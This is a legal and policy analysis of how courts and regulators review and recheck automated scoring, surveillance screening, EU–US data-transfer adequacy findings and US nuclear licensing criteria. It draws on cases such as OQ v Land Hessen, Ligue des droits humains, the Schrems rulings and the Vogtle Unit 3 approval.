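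Random checks in other districts would have been useful too. An authority that looks for fraud only in poor neighborhoods will find it only there, and may take this as proof that it was right to look there. According to a commentary on OpenGlobalRights, comparable Dutch systems for detecting tax fraud by people on middle and higher incomes met fierce opposition and soon disappeared.

### Who decides when a bank follows a score?

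The judges in The Hague used general principles from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, but didn't decide whether SyRI had broken its specific rules, which people usually rely on when they challenge private scoring companies. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

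A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to list the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, much as the developer of COMPAS had done. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe OQ an explanation. SCHUFA, which had the information, could say that it made no decision, and the bank that made the decision generally wouldn't have the information.

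Under the ruling, a national law that permits such decisions must also require appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimize errors and prevent discrimination. The company must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, so a company that never measures its errors should find it hard to defend itself. The CJEU also held that courts may fully review the data-protection regulator's decision on OQ's complaint, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that judges could check only whether the regulator had handled the complaint properly.

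This depends on how lenders use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse the loan. A judge in another case could test that by asking the lender how many applicants with poor scores it had approved. If it had approved 300 of 1,000, the agency would have a reasonable argument that its score didn't determine the lender's decisions.

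A Munich regional court, LG München II (2025), held that a company didn't have to explain its scoring logic because there was no automated decision. The court also accepted that the algorithm was a trade secret.

### A good score and a refused phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman called CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that showed very good credit. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't explain the refusal.

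An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert said she needed the personal data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also said the company should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the answer.

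The CJEU, by contrast, held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a form that CK can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The CJEU suggested that a court might accept an account of how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the company might write that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

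That statement is more useful to most people than a page of algebra, and CK could immediately correct a wrong date in it. The expert's list was harder to read but much easier to check. With the statement alone, CK couldn't tell whether it was true. This is a serious weakness unless somebody else checks it, because Dun & Bradstreet had apparently already given her information that didn't match the real assessment.

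The CJEU did provide for that, at least in part. If a company believes the information it owes a person contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore can't apply a law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The duty may leave a gap because it covers information that the company owes to the person. A company might argue that it doesn't owe CK the full formula and so needn't give it to a judge either. Regulators have a separate power to demand any information they need for their work, and their staff must keep it confidential. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more disputes about when and how the handover should happen, and more work for regulators. That work could be extensive. Blasek (2025) reports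 in lecture slides that SCHUFA used more than 250 criteria for scores in six industries, over 100 of them partly hard to explain.

OQ's case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled on November 19, 2025. Her score was 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. According to the court's press release, quoted by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, general information wasn't enough, and SCHUFA must describe how it had used her particular data. The regulator had to intervene but could choose how.

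### What a judge can learn behind closed doors

If Dun & Bradstreet gave the Vienna court its formula and CK's data in confidence, an expert could recalculate her score and see whether it matches the good result she received or the bad one the operator used. They could also check whether the formula uses her sex, or gives her neighborhood so much weight that it might act as a proxy for ethnicity. If the formula were a large learned model, reading the weights would reveal little, so the expert would need to run the software and vary the inputs.

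If only the judge sees the material, though, the company is the only party that can explain it, and nobody can point out a misleading answer. An EU directive on trade secrets offers a better arrangement, which the Vienna court considered as a model. It lets judges limit access to documents and hearings to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Judges can also publish a version of the judgment without the secrets.

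Recalculating the score can show only whether the company followed its own formula. If OQ's 85.96% was a forecast of repayment, about 86 in every 100 people with that score should repay. Checking this requires repayment records. If 5,000 borrowers had scores close to 86% and 4,750 of them repaid, their repayment rate was 95%, and the formula underrated them even though the arithmetic was correct. Breaking the records down by age, sex or origin would show whether it underrated some groups more than others.

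The records would also leave out people who were refused loans, much as reoffending studies leave out prisoners who have not been released. A lender could fill that gap by approving a small random share of applicants with poor scores, but it would probably lose money, and I doubt many lenders would volunteer. A court that wants to know whether the refusals were justified may have to accept an estimate based on the people banks did approve.

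The judge must also establish that the company used this formula on the day in question. The Vienna expert's list of a year's scores would help, because a change of formula should show up in it. But old data can be erased before a court examines it. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased OQ's disputed score. By autumn 2025, seven years after she complained to the regulator, SCHUFA was working on a new and more transparent scoring model.

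## EU rulings that let a measure last only while its reasons do

The CJEU's credit-score rulings were about what a company must explain to one person. In cases about surveillance and data transfers, the same court has allowed a measure only while a certain condition holds, such as the existence of a terrorist threat or another country's protection of privacy. It has required governments and the European Commission to keep checking that condition. These rulings come close to a general duty to recheck, but that duty has proved difficult to enforce in court.

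### Searching everyone's traffic while a threat lasts

French law allows the authorities to have telecoms companies run automated searches of customers' traffic and location data. The authorities set the search criteria to find links that might point to a terrorist threat. In November 2015 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and others began challenging the surveillance rules at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

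In the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2020), the judges called these searches a particularly serious intrusion, because they cover everyone who uses a phone or the internet. A state may run them only when it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", and only for a strictly limited period. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to review the authorization. The reviewer has to verify that such a threat exists and that the authorities observe the required conditions and safeguards. The judgment sets out the main ones:

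- The searches last no longer than is strictly necessary.
- The models and criteria are specific and reliable enough to pick out people whom officials might reasonably suspect of terrorism.
- They don't discriminate, and they don't rest on sensitive data such as religion or health alone.
- A person re-examines each match before the authorities act against anyone.
- Someone regularly re-examines the models, criteria and databases to make sure they are reliable and up to date.

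Several of these conditions are technical, but the CJEU set no maximum error rate and didn't say who should carry out the regular re-examination. Re-examining each match could also take a lot of staff. If a search covers 50 million people and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, staff have to check 5,000 innocent people.

A reviewer judging whether the threat exists will depend heavily on intelligence from the agencies that want the searches. The Conseil d'État faced this problem in April 2021, when it applied the ruling to a related French rule on storing traffic data, which the CJEU had made subject to the same threat test. It found that France did face such a threat and ordered the government to reassess the threat periodically. It also held that France's surveillance oversight commission needed binding powers, although the Prime Minister had never overridden the commission's objections.

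The government has since ordered companies to store the data for one year at a time, first in October 2021 and again in October 2022. Ministers therefore have to state publicly each year that the threat continues, which gives opponents a new decision to challenge. But "foreseeable" is a broad word, and it's hard to imagine a government reporting that it could foresee no serious threat to national security.

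### Five false matches out of six

A 2016 directive requires airlines flying into or out of the EU to send their booking data, known as passenger name records, to national police units. The units automatically compare the data with police databases and with pre-set criteria meant to pick out suspicious travel. A person must review every match, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged Belgium's version of these rules, which also covered travel within the EU.

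In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU had an error figure to consider from a Commission review. Staff checks had found that at least five in six people flagged automatically in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

The court upheld the system anyway. It accepted that the false matches and the possibility of missed offenders made the system less suitable for its purpose. But automated searches had already helped identify dangerous passengers, and the judges thought the system's suitability depended mainly on whether the human check worked properly.

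This is reasonable if the check comes before anyone is stopped. Suppose the software flags 600 passengers, and staff clear 500 of them at their desks and pass 100 to the police. The 500 lose some privacy, but nobody questions them at the airport. The five-in-six figure only measures how often staff disagree with the software. It doesn't show how many of the 100 had any connection to terrorism or serious crime, or whether staff wrongly cleared anyone. As with the street cameras, it also leaves out anyone the software missed.

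The CJEU upheld the directive by interpreting it strictly. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that staff must have clear, objective criteria for reviewing matches, and that a passenger must learn enough to decide whether to go to court. A court that hears such a case must be able to examine the search criteria and how the program applies them, which the judges in the SyRI case could not do. The authorities could previously keep every passenger's data for five years, but now they may keep it for longer than six months only if the passenger has an objective link to terrorism or serious crime.

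The authorities must also review the search criteria regularly, in light of experience, to reduce false matches as far as possible. The court set no target for this reduction, so a country whose staff reject five out of six matches two years in a row could say that it had reviewed its criteria and found nothing better. To test that claim, a judge would need both years' figures and some evidence of what the country had tried.

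### Criteria that rewrite themselves

The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The CJEU held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why they flagged a passenger, which prevents the passenger from challenging the result effectively. *Court ruling on passenger data*, a statement by European Parliament member Patrick Breyer, describes this as a ban on black-box machine learning for risk scores.

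The court's first reason doesn't cover a model that engineers train once, freeze and submit for approval, because that model doesn't rewrite its own criteria. But it may be just as hard to explain, so the second reason could still count against it. The judgment predates the EU AI Act and doesn't fully settle the matter. Freezing the model would at least help a court test it, because an expert could examine the same version that flagged the passenger. If the model updated itself every night, that version might no longer exist by the hearing.

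### Flights within the EU

The court also applied the threat test to flights within the EU. A state may screen passengers on all of them only when it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat, and only for a limited time and subject to review. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the same limit applies to other transport within the EU. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, expected this limit to be an obstacle for countries considering such checks on trains and buses.

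Without such a threat, a state must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports where there are signs that screening is needed. It must regularly review the selection as circumstances change. A route must come off the list when the reason for including it ends, which makes this stricter than London's hotspot rule, under which a quarter of the map always qualifies.

National courts have applied the ruling slowly. An administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled against the German federal police's handling of passenger data in December 2022. Belgium's Constitutional Court, which had referred the original case to the CJEU, struck down parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. In March 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, was still issuing recommendations on how to implement the ruling.

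These rulings dealt with what the authorities were allowed to do and did not produce a new measurement of errors. The five-in-six figure for 2018 and 2019 still appears to be the latest for the EU as a whole, perhaps partly because of the directive's reporting rules. Each year, countries must report at least how many passengers' data they collected and how many people they identified for further examination. They do not have to report how many of those matches were false, which is the number the CJEU wanted reduced.

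### What Schrems won in 2015

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that protect it less well. If the Commission finds that a country's protection is adequate, meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's, companies can send data there without further authorization. Such a finding is mostly about law and institutions, not software, but it can also go out of date, and another government controls the facts behind it.

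In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The regulator declined to investigate because the Commission had decided in 2000 that the United States protected data adequately under an arrangement called Safe Harbor. Schrems went to an Irish court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

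In *Schrems I*, decided in October 2015, the CJEU struck down the Commission's finding. It held that because protection abroad can change, the Commission must check periodically, and whenever evidence casts doubt on a finding, that the finding is "still factually and legally justified". Courts examining a finding's validity must also consider what has happened since the Commission adopted it.

The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, and the CJEU struck it down in *Schrems II* in July 2020. Nash (2025) explains in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that American law still permitted disproportionate access to European data, and that the official who handled complaints about surveillance lacked independence and binding powers.

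Schrems won both cases by showing that the Commission's approval was wrong from the start, not that it had become outdated. In 2015 the CJEU objected that the Commission had never actually found that the United States ensured adequate protection, and the faults it identified in 2020 had existed when the Commission approved Privacy Shield. The duty to recheck became part of EU law, and the GDPR now requires continuous monitoring and a review at least every four years. But the CJEU has yet to strike down a finding about the United States because the Commission neglected that duty.

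### The facts of July 2023

The Commission's third finding, adopted on July 10, 2023, approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. It relied on an executive order by President Biden that limited surveillance and led to the creation of a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. According to Digital Policy Alert's *General Court of European Union dismissed challenge*, Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, filed a challenge on September 6, 2023. The case went to the General Court, an EU court whose rulings can be appealed to the CJEU.

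Latombe argued that the Data Protection Review Court wasn't independent, partly because the US Attorney General chose its judges after consulting a privacy oversight board that was part of the executive. The General Court replied that the board was an independent agency and dismissed his case on September 3, 2025.

By then, President Trump had fired the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without the quorum it needed for much of its work. Two of them sued. A judge ordered their reinstatement, but an appeals court suspended the order in July 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

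The General Court took none of this into account. It confirmed that the United States ensured adequate protection "on the date of adoption" of the finding, according to the Maltese regulator IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025). A CJEU summary says the General Court noted that the Commission must monitor the American rules continuously and may suspend, amend or repeal its finding if they change. That left the Commission to decide whether protection was still adequate.

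Lawyers disagree about whether the General Court had to judge the finding on the facts at adoption. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, writes that the court departed from earlier CJEU rulings, which looked at the facts at the time of the challenge. Nash thinks the type of lawsuit limited the judges to the facts at adoption. Schrems's cases reached the CJEU through national courts, while Latombe asked the General Court directly to annul the finding, and in such actions EU judges normally consider only the facts at the time the institution acted. But the CJEU stated its rule about later events in general terms in *Schrems I*, so it could extend that rule to direct challenges.

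Latombe's appeal may not give the Court of Justice a chance to rule on the date of assessment, because none of the four grounds listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) disputes it. He brought the appeal on October 31, 2025, and Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that it was still pending on November 19, 2026.

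### Too early to say "still"

A person who wants an EU court to annul a measure directly has about two months from its publication to sue, and little is likely to have changed by then. If the judges consider only the facts at adoption, changes during the lawsuit don't count either, so nobody can use such a lawsuit to argue that the measure is no longer justified.

Suppose someone challenged the city's face-matching camera soon after its approval in 2024, and before the hearing a software update raised its false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Judges following the approach in *Latombe* would examine only the 2024 test, while the rule in *Schrems I* would let them consider the new rate as well.

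Courts have good reasons to fix the date of assessment. Judges who consider later facts may have to decide matters that the responsible authority has never examined. They may also have to work out when a lawful measure stopped being lawful, a question the justices in *Chastleton* left to a trial court. But with a fixed date, the authority alone decides whether its approval still holds, and admitting that it doesn't may be expensive. More than 3,700 organizations were using the Data Privacy Framework in November 2026, according to Duball.

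A claimant can avoid the two-month limit by complaining to a national regulator, as Schrems did. The complaint can then reach a national court and, from there, the CJEU. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Future of the EU-U.S. DPF* (2025) summarizes a panel on which law professor Theodore Christakis argued that this was the proper route. He expected the CJEU to find that Latombe had no right to sue, since he is in the same position as millions of other people whose data is sent to the US. Joe Jones, another panelist, expected the judges to decide the substance because the matter is so important. If Christakis is right, the appeal will end without a ruling even on the facts of 2023.

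### A fact that ended on June 29, 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the promises that American companies make under the Data Privacy Framework. In its 2023 finding, the European Commission wrote that a president could remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president needs no such reason. The ruling gives an exact date when a fact supporting the finding stopped being true, but nobody could name such a date for most technical conditions.

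The same day, Schrems's organization, noyb, counted 259 places where the finding relied on the FTC and called on the Commission to withdraw the finding (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*). Two weeks later, EDRi and 36 other signatories asked for an immediate reassessment in *When the facts change, adequacy must be reviewed* (2026). On July 31, the chair of the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affected its finding (Talus 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*).

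Officials on both sides of the Atlantic say it makes no practical difference. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the U.S. Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that the FTC still had the power and the duty to enforce companies' commitments. Outside experts Propp and Swire defend another part of the framework, arguing in *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* that Europeans still have a way to complain about surveillance.

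Greenstein's point is about whether the FTC acts, and figures on its cases could support it. But EU law also requires a regulator to be independent. *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) points out that the CJEU has required this even of authorities that supervise only private companies, so that they can act free of political influence. A good enforcement record wouldn't show what the FTC would do if the president wanted a company left alone. The article concludes that the Commission must review its finding, and suggests that the president could restore enough independence by executive order.

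The Commission says only that the matter is under "ongoing assessment". Noyb had said it would sue within weeks if the Commission didn't act, according to PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* (2026), but Schrems hadn't lodged a new challenge by November 19. The two-month deadline for challenging the 2023 finding directly has passed, so he would presumably have to start with a national regulator again or challenge a newer decision, such as a refusal to withdraw the finding.

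### Who starts a recheck?

Private individuals and campaign groups started all five of these cases:

| Case | Who started it | First legal step | EU ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schrems I* | Max Schrems | June 2013 | October 2015 | 2 years 3 months |
| *La Quadrature du Net* | Digital-rights groups | November 2015 | October 2020 | 4 years 10 months |
| *Schrems II* | Max Schrems | December 2015 | July 2020 | 4 years 7 months |
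| *Ligue des droits humains* | A human-rights group | July 2017 | June 2022 | 4 years 11 months |
| *Latombe* | Philippe Latombe | September 2023 | September 2025 | 2 years, appeal pending |

The people affected often waited longer, because two of the cases then had to go back to national courts. The Belgian passengers waited more than six years in total. Safe Harbor had been in use for 15 years when the Court of Justice struck it down, and Privacy Shield for four.

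Scheduled reviews are quicker but can miss the event that matters. The Commission completed its first review of the Data Privacy Framework in October 2024, about three months before Trump fired the oversight board members. If the rules had also required a review whenever a fact named in the finding changed, both the firings and the FTC ruling would have triggered one.

Such a rule works only if somebody notices the change. Campaigners and regulators had written to the European Commission within five weeks of the FTC ruling, because U.S. Supreme Court judgments are public and widely read by lawyers. If the share of matches that were false in a country's passenger screening rose from five in six to nine in ten, the police staff who check matches would know first, and the directive's minimum reporting rules wouldn't require them to tell anyone.

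## Nuclear licensing: permission that depends on verified technical criteria

A company that builds a reactor in the United States can't load fuel until the regulator finds that the plant meets a list of criteria written into its license. Once the plant is running, government inspectors work at the site, and the operator must shut the reactor down or take other specified steps when certain safety equipment fails. Nuclear power is probably the most developed example of condition-based authorization, which is permission that lasts only while stated conditions are met and can be checked. Judges play a small part in this system. In 1978, top courts in the United States and West Germany ruled that judges should mostly leave decisions about nuclear risk to others.

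### A farm near a breeder reactor

In December 1972, West German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Fast breeders are meant to produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An appeal court thought parliament should have written more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

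In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court accepted the open wording of a law that allowed a nuclear license only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". Parliament could have referred to "generally recognized technical rules" instead. A court can apply such rules by finding out what most practicing engineers think, but the rules lag behind new technology. A "state of the art" standard keeps up better but requires judges to establish more difficult facts, and "existing scientific knowledge" goes further in both respects. The standard that is easiest for judges to apply is therefore also the most likely to miss a new hazard. The court thought that rigid criteria, even if they could be written, would set safety back.

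The judges also let officials license a plant with some residual risk of an accident, but the worse the possible harm, the less likely it had to be. The court left the risk assessment to the executive, which could keep adjusting safety measures. The judges saw little use in taking evidence on the long-term dangers of breeder reactors, because these depended mainly on future politics.

The court said the constitution may oblige parliament to reconsider a law if unforeseen developments call its basis into question. It set no date for this and left the "responsible political organs" to judge whether a danger had become probable enough, so parliament itself decides when its duty applies.

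Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but the party governing the state had turned against nuclear power, and the plant never received its operating permit. The project ended in March 1991, according to the project history *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*. Because the law required further permits after the first one, the state could still refuse permission without anyone having to win a lawsuit.

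### A zero for nuclear waste

The American cases began with a table that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor used to list the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, so that licensing boards wouldn't have to work them out again for each plant. The first version had no figure for long-term waste storage, because staff expected somebody to develop a safe method. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the table and a license for the Vermont Yankee plant. An appeals court held that the agency's procedures had been inadequate.

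In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court's ruling, holding that courts generally can't make an agency use more procedure than the statutes require. ELR's commentary *Vermont Yankee* (1978) notes an exception for "extremely compelling circumstances". A judge who thinks the agency should have let opponents cross-examine its experts can therefore seldom order it to do so. But the judge can still ask whether the record supports the decision, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court on that question.

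By 1979 the table put future releases from buried waste at zero. The NRC called the evidence that a suitable site could be found "tentative but favorable", but licensing boards had to use the zero figure and couldn't weigh the doubts. The appeals court found this arbitrary, and the U.S. Supreme Court again reversed the appeals court in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983). Justice O'Connor pointed out that the zero figure had a limited purpose and that other figures in the table overestimated releases. She also wrote that when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, "a reviewing court must generally be at its most deferential".

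O'Connor contrasted such predictions with "simple findings of fact", which limits how far the ruling should reach. Somebody can count how many passers-by a police camera wrongly flagged last month, even if counting takes some skill, so that number is a fact rather than a prediction like whether waste will stay in a salt bed for thousands of years.

The NRC's staff calculated that a meteor big enough to damage a nuclear waste repository would hit a given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years. They had no estimate of the chance that politicians would agree on a site, and the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted the agency to address directly whether it should license reactors at all while the waste problem was unsolved, instead of obscuring the answer with a table of numbers. In *New York v. NRC* (2012),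 a federal appeals court, though deferential to the agency, threw out a later NRC finding about waste, partly because the agency hadn't examined what would happen if nobody ever built a repository.

*Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) describes judicial deference as arguably at its peak when agencies deal with scientific matters. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended a different kind of deference, the kind given to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (Hammond, 2024) separates an agency's knowledge of its own statute from the scientific competence that *Baltimore Gas* emphasized. The NRC's finding that a wall is strong enough should still receive deference, while its reading of the law on hearings may not.

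### How Vogtle got permission to start

American utilities used to need one license to build a reactor and another to run it, which meant that a finished plant could still face a dispute over its operating license. The newer combined license settles most questions before construction. It lists the inspections, tests and analyses the operator must perform and the acceptance criteria the results must meet. By statute, meeting those criteria must be enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the operator has built the plant, and will run it, as the license and the law require. The procedure then runs as follows:

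1. As the operator completes each item, it sends the NRC a closure notice explaining how it met the criterion. If new information later undermines that explanation, it must send another notice showing that the criterion is still met.
2. At least 225 days before it plans to load fuel, the operator describes how it will complete the remaining items. The NRC also invites the public to request a hearing.
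3. The operator reports that every item is complete.
4. The NRC decides whether all the criteria are met. If they are, the operator may load fuel and start the reactor.

The NRC (2022) announced that Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first reactor to reach this stage. Unit 4 followed a year later.

| Step | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined license | February 2012 | February 2012 |
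| Invitation to request a hearing | February 2020 | February 2022 |
| Operator reports all items complete | July 29, 2022 | July 20, 2023 |
| NRC finds all criteria met | August 3, 2022 | July 28, 2023 |
| Commercial operation | July 2023 | April 2024 |

The NRC needed only five days for Unit 3 and eight for Unit 4 because its staff had reviewed the notices as they arrived. Unit 3's license originally had 875 entries, 819 from the reactor's standard design (the Westinghouse AP1000) and 56 specific to the site. By July 2022, amendments had merged entries and removed duplicates, leaving 398.

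The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* explains how staff checked the plant's technical criteria. They read every closure notice, but only to see whether it contained enough information to support the operator's claim. Inspectors independently verified a selected sample of the work and compared some notices with the files behind them. For the other items, the NRC relied largely on what the operator, Southern Nuclear, had written. An inspector at Vogtle also read the operator's internal problem reports every day, so the NRC still had much more evidence than South Wales Police had when it accepted a supplier's word about facial recognition. Three of Unit 3's criteria needed a second notice after new information emerged.

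Once the NRC makes its finding, the acceptance criteria stop being requirements. This makes sense for checking whether a builder poured a wall correctly, but it means the finding establishes only that the criteria were met on August 3, 2022. After that, the plant's safety depends on other rules.

### What an opponent may dispute

A person who wants a hearing at this stage must show, with evidence, that a particular criterion has not been or will not be met. They must also explain what would go wrong in operation as a result and why the public would then lack adequate protection. They can't argue in the request that the criteria are too weak, because the NRC approved the criteria with the license. That argument requires a separate petition.

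Nuclear Watch South, a campaign group without a lawyer, sought a hearing on Unit 3 in April 2020. Southern Nuclear had listed 280 items as open that January. The group disputed two, which concerned concrete walls inside the reactor buildings and the shield building around the reactor, and argued that Southern Nuclear's descriptions of the remaining work had too little detail to assess. The commissioners refused the hearing that June. They wrote in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2020) that the group hadn't first asked the company for the missing information, had identified no flaw in the planned test methods, and had supplied an expert's conclusions without his reasons.

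Those defects are real, and an ordinary court might have found them too. But the rules are also demanding for an outsider. The operator only has to send the NRC a summary and can keep the test reports at the site, where NRC inspectors may read them. Even if the group had won a hearing, it would have had to move quickly. According to NRC slides, the agency planned to reach a decision within about 75 to 89 days when witnesses testified, and the commissioners could let the reactor run in the meantime if they judged that safe.

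### Three inches, then two and a sixteenth

A more specific dispute concerned the gap between two of Unit 3's buildings. One criterion required at least 3 inches between the auxiliary building, which houses safety equipment, and the neighboring annex, so that an inch would remain even in the strongest earthquake the design had to withstand. In 2018 the NRC had lowered this minimum from 4 inches. But the builders left a bulge partway up the auxiliary building's wall that narrowed the gap to 2 3/16 inches. In February 2020 Southern Nuclear asked the NRC to lower the minimum at that spot to 2 1/16 inches.

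Changing a criterion to fit a wall that fails it looks bad. The company argued that the 3 inches had only ever been a means of keeping the final inch, and that its computer models showed the inch was still safe. The old minimum let the buildings move 2 inches closer together before cutting into that inch, and the new one allows 1 1/16 inches. The change is therefore acceptable only if the models correctly predict that the buildings will move less than that, which a judge couldn't determine by measuring the gap.

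The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (BREDL) asked for a hearing, arguing that the reactor's foundation was sinking. NRC staff issued the amendment on August 4, 2020, under a rule that lets them do so before a hearing if they find that the change poses no significant hazard. Opponents can't challenge that finding in the hearing process. Six days later, a licensing board ruled that BREDL had the right to take part but had raised no issue that met the rules for a hearing (NRC, another *Memorandum and Order*, 2020). According to BREDL (2020), the board agreed that the group had been denied documents it was entitled to see, but dismissed the case anyway. The commissioners refused to reopen the case in March 2021 (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 2021).

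### Judges with technical training

An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a three-member panel inside the NRC, heard BREDL's request. By statute, one member must be qualified to conduct legal proceedings, and the other two can have technical or other qualifications that the NRC considers appropriate. G. Paul Bollwerk chaired this panel, and Sue Abreu and Gary Arnold were the other members. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court.

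This arrangement seems to address the problem the Wisconsin justices raised in *Loomis*, that they weren't in a position to evaluate research on risk scores. Two members of a licensing board can follow an engineer's calculation without another expert to explain it, and they can question the engineer directly. When this board asked what would happen if the two buildings collided, the company's lawyer said it wasn't claiming that a collision would have no safety consequences.

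But technical members can weigh evidence only in cases that reach a hearing. The board dismissed BREDL's request under the rules on what a petition must contain, so it never held a hearing on the seismic models. When five groups opposed the combined license itself in 2008, a board admitted one of their objections, about storing low-level waste, but later decided it without a full hearing. The challenge to Unit 3's concrete went straight to the commissioners. A government that wanted similar courts for software would have to decide how much a challenger must know before the technical judges look at the case.

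### After start-up

When the NRC cleared Unit 3, it moved the plant into its inspection program for operating reactors. Veil (2022), in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)*, told the commissioners that the company also had to comply with the plant's technical specifications before loading fuel, and that the finding on the criteria didn't cover that compliance. These specifications set operating limits, such as which pumps must be working. If a limit isn't met, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a fixed remedy, without waiting for the NRC to notice or a judge to order it.

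Resident inspectors, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employees who work at the plant, check from day to day whether it still meets its license conditions. The company running the plant must report serious events within hours and follow up in writing. The NRC can order changes or suspend a license, immediately if safety requires it. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

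Courts can review whether the NRC was right to issue a license, but they leave it almost entirely to the NRC to decide whether a reactor is still safe. Anyone can petition the NRC to act against a running plant, but if it refuses, federal courts have generally treated the refusal as a matter for the agency's discretion.

### The regulator after 2025

The arrangement depends on a regulator willing to refuse permission. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to license reactors faster (Executive Order 14300). In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, who had chaired the commission when it cleared Unit 3. The law protects NRC commissioners from dismissal in the same terms that once protected FTC members, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* that protection is probably weak. The White House now also reviews the NRC's rules.

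The NRC finished several changes in the fall of 2026:

- **Test data.** Applicants may rely on results from demonstration reactors approved by the Energy and War Departments. As Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports, they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.
- **Hearings.** A rule of October 30 aims to resolve most contested cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America.
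- **Outside experts.** The independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

It has also proposed broader revisions, including a 553-page licensing rule covered by Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

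The rule on test data is stricter than the treatment of COMPAS in Wisconsin, where judges could use scores that nobody had validated for the state. The committee's narrower role is more worrying for judicial review because, under *Baltimore Gas*, judges trust the agency's expertise and read the record it made. If the committee does not review a familiar design, that record will contain one fewer independent opinion, which a deferential court cannot replace.

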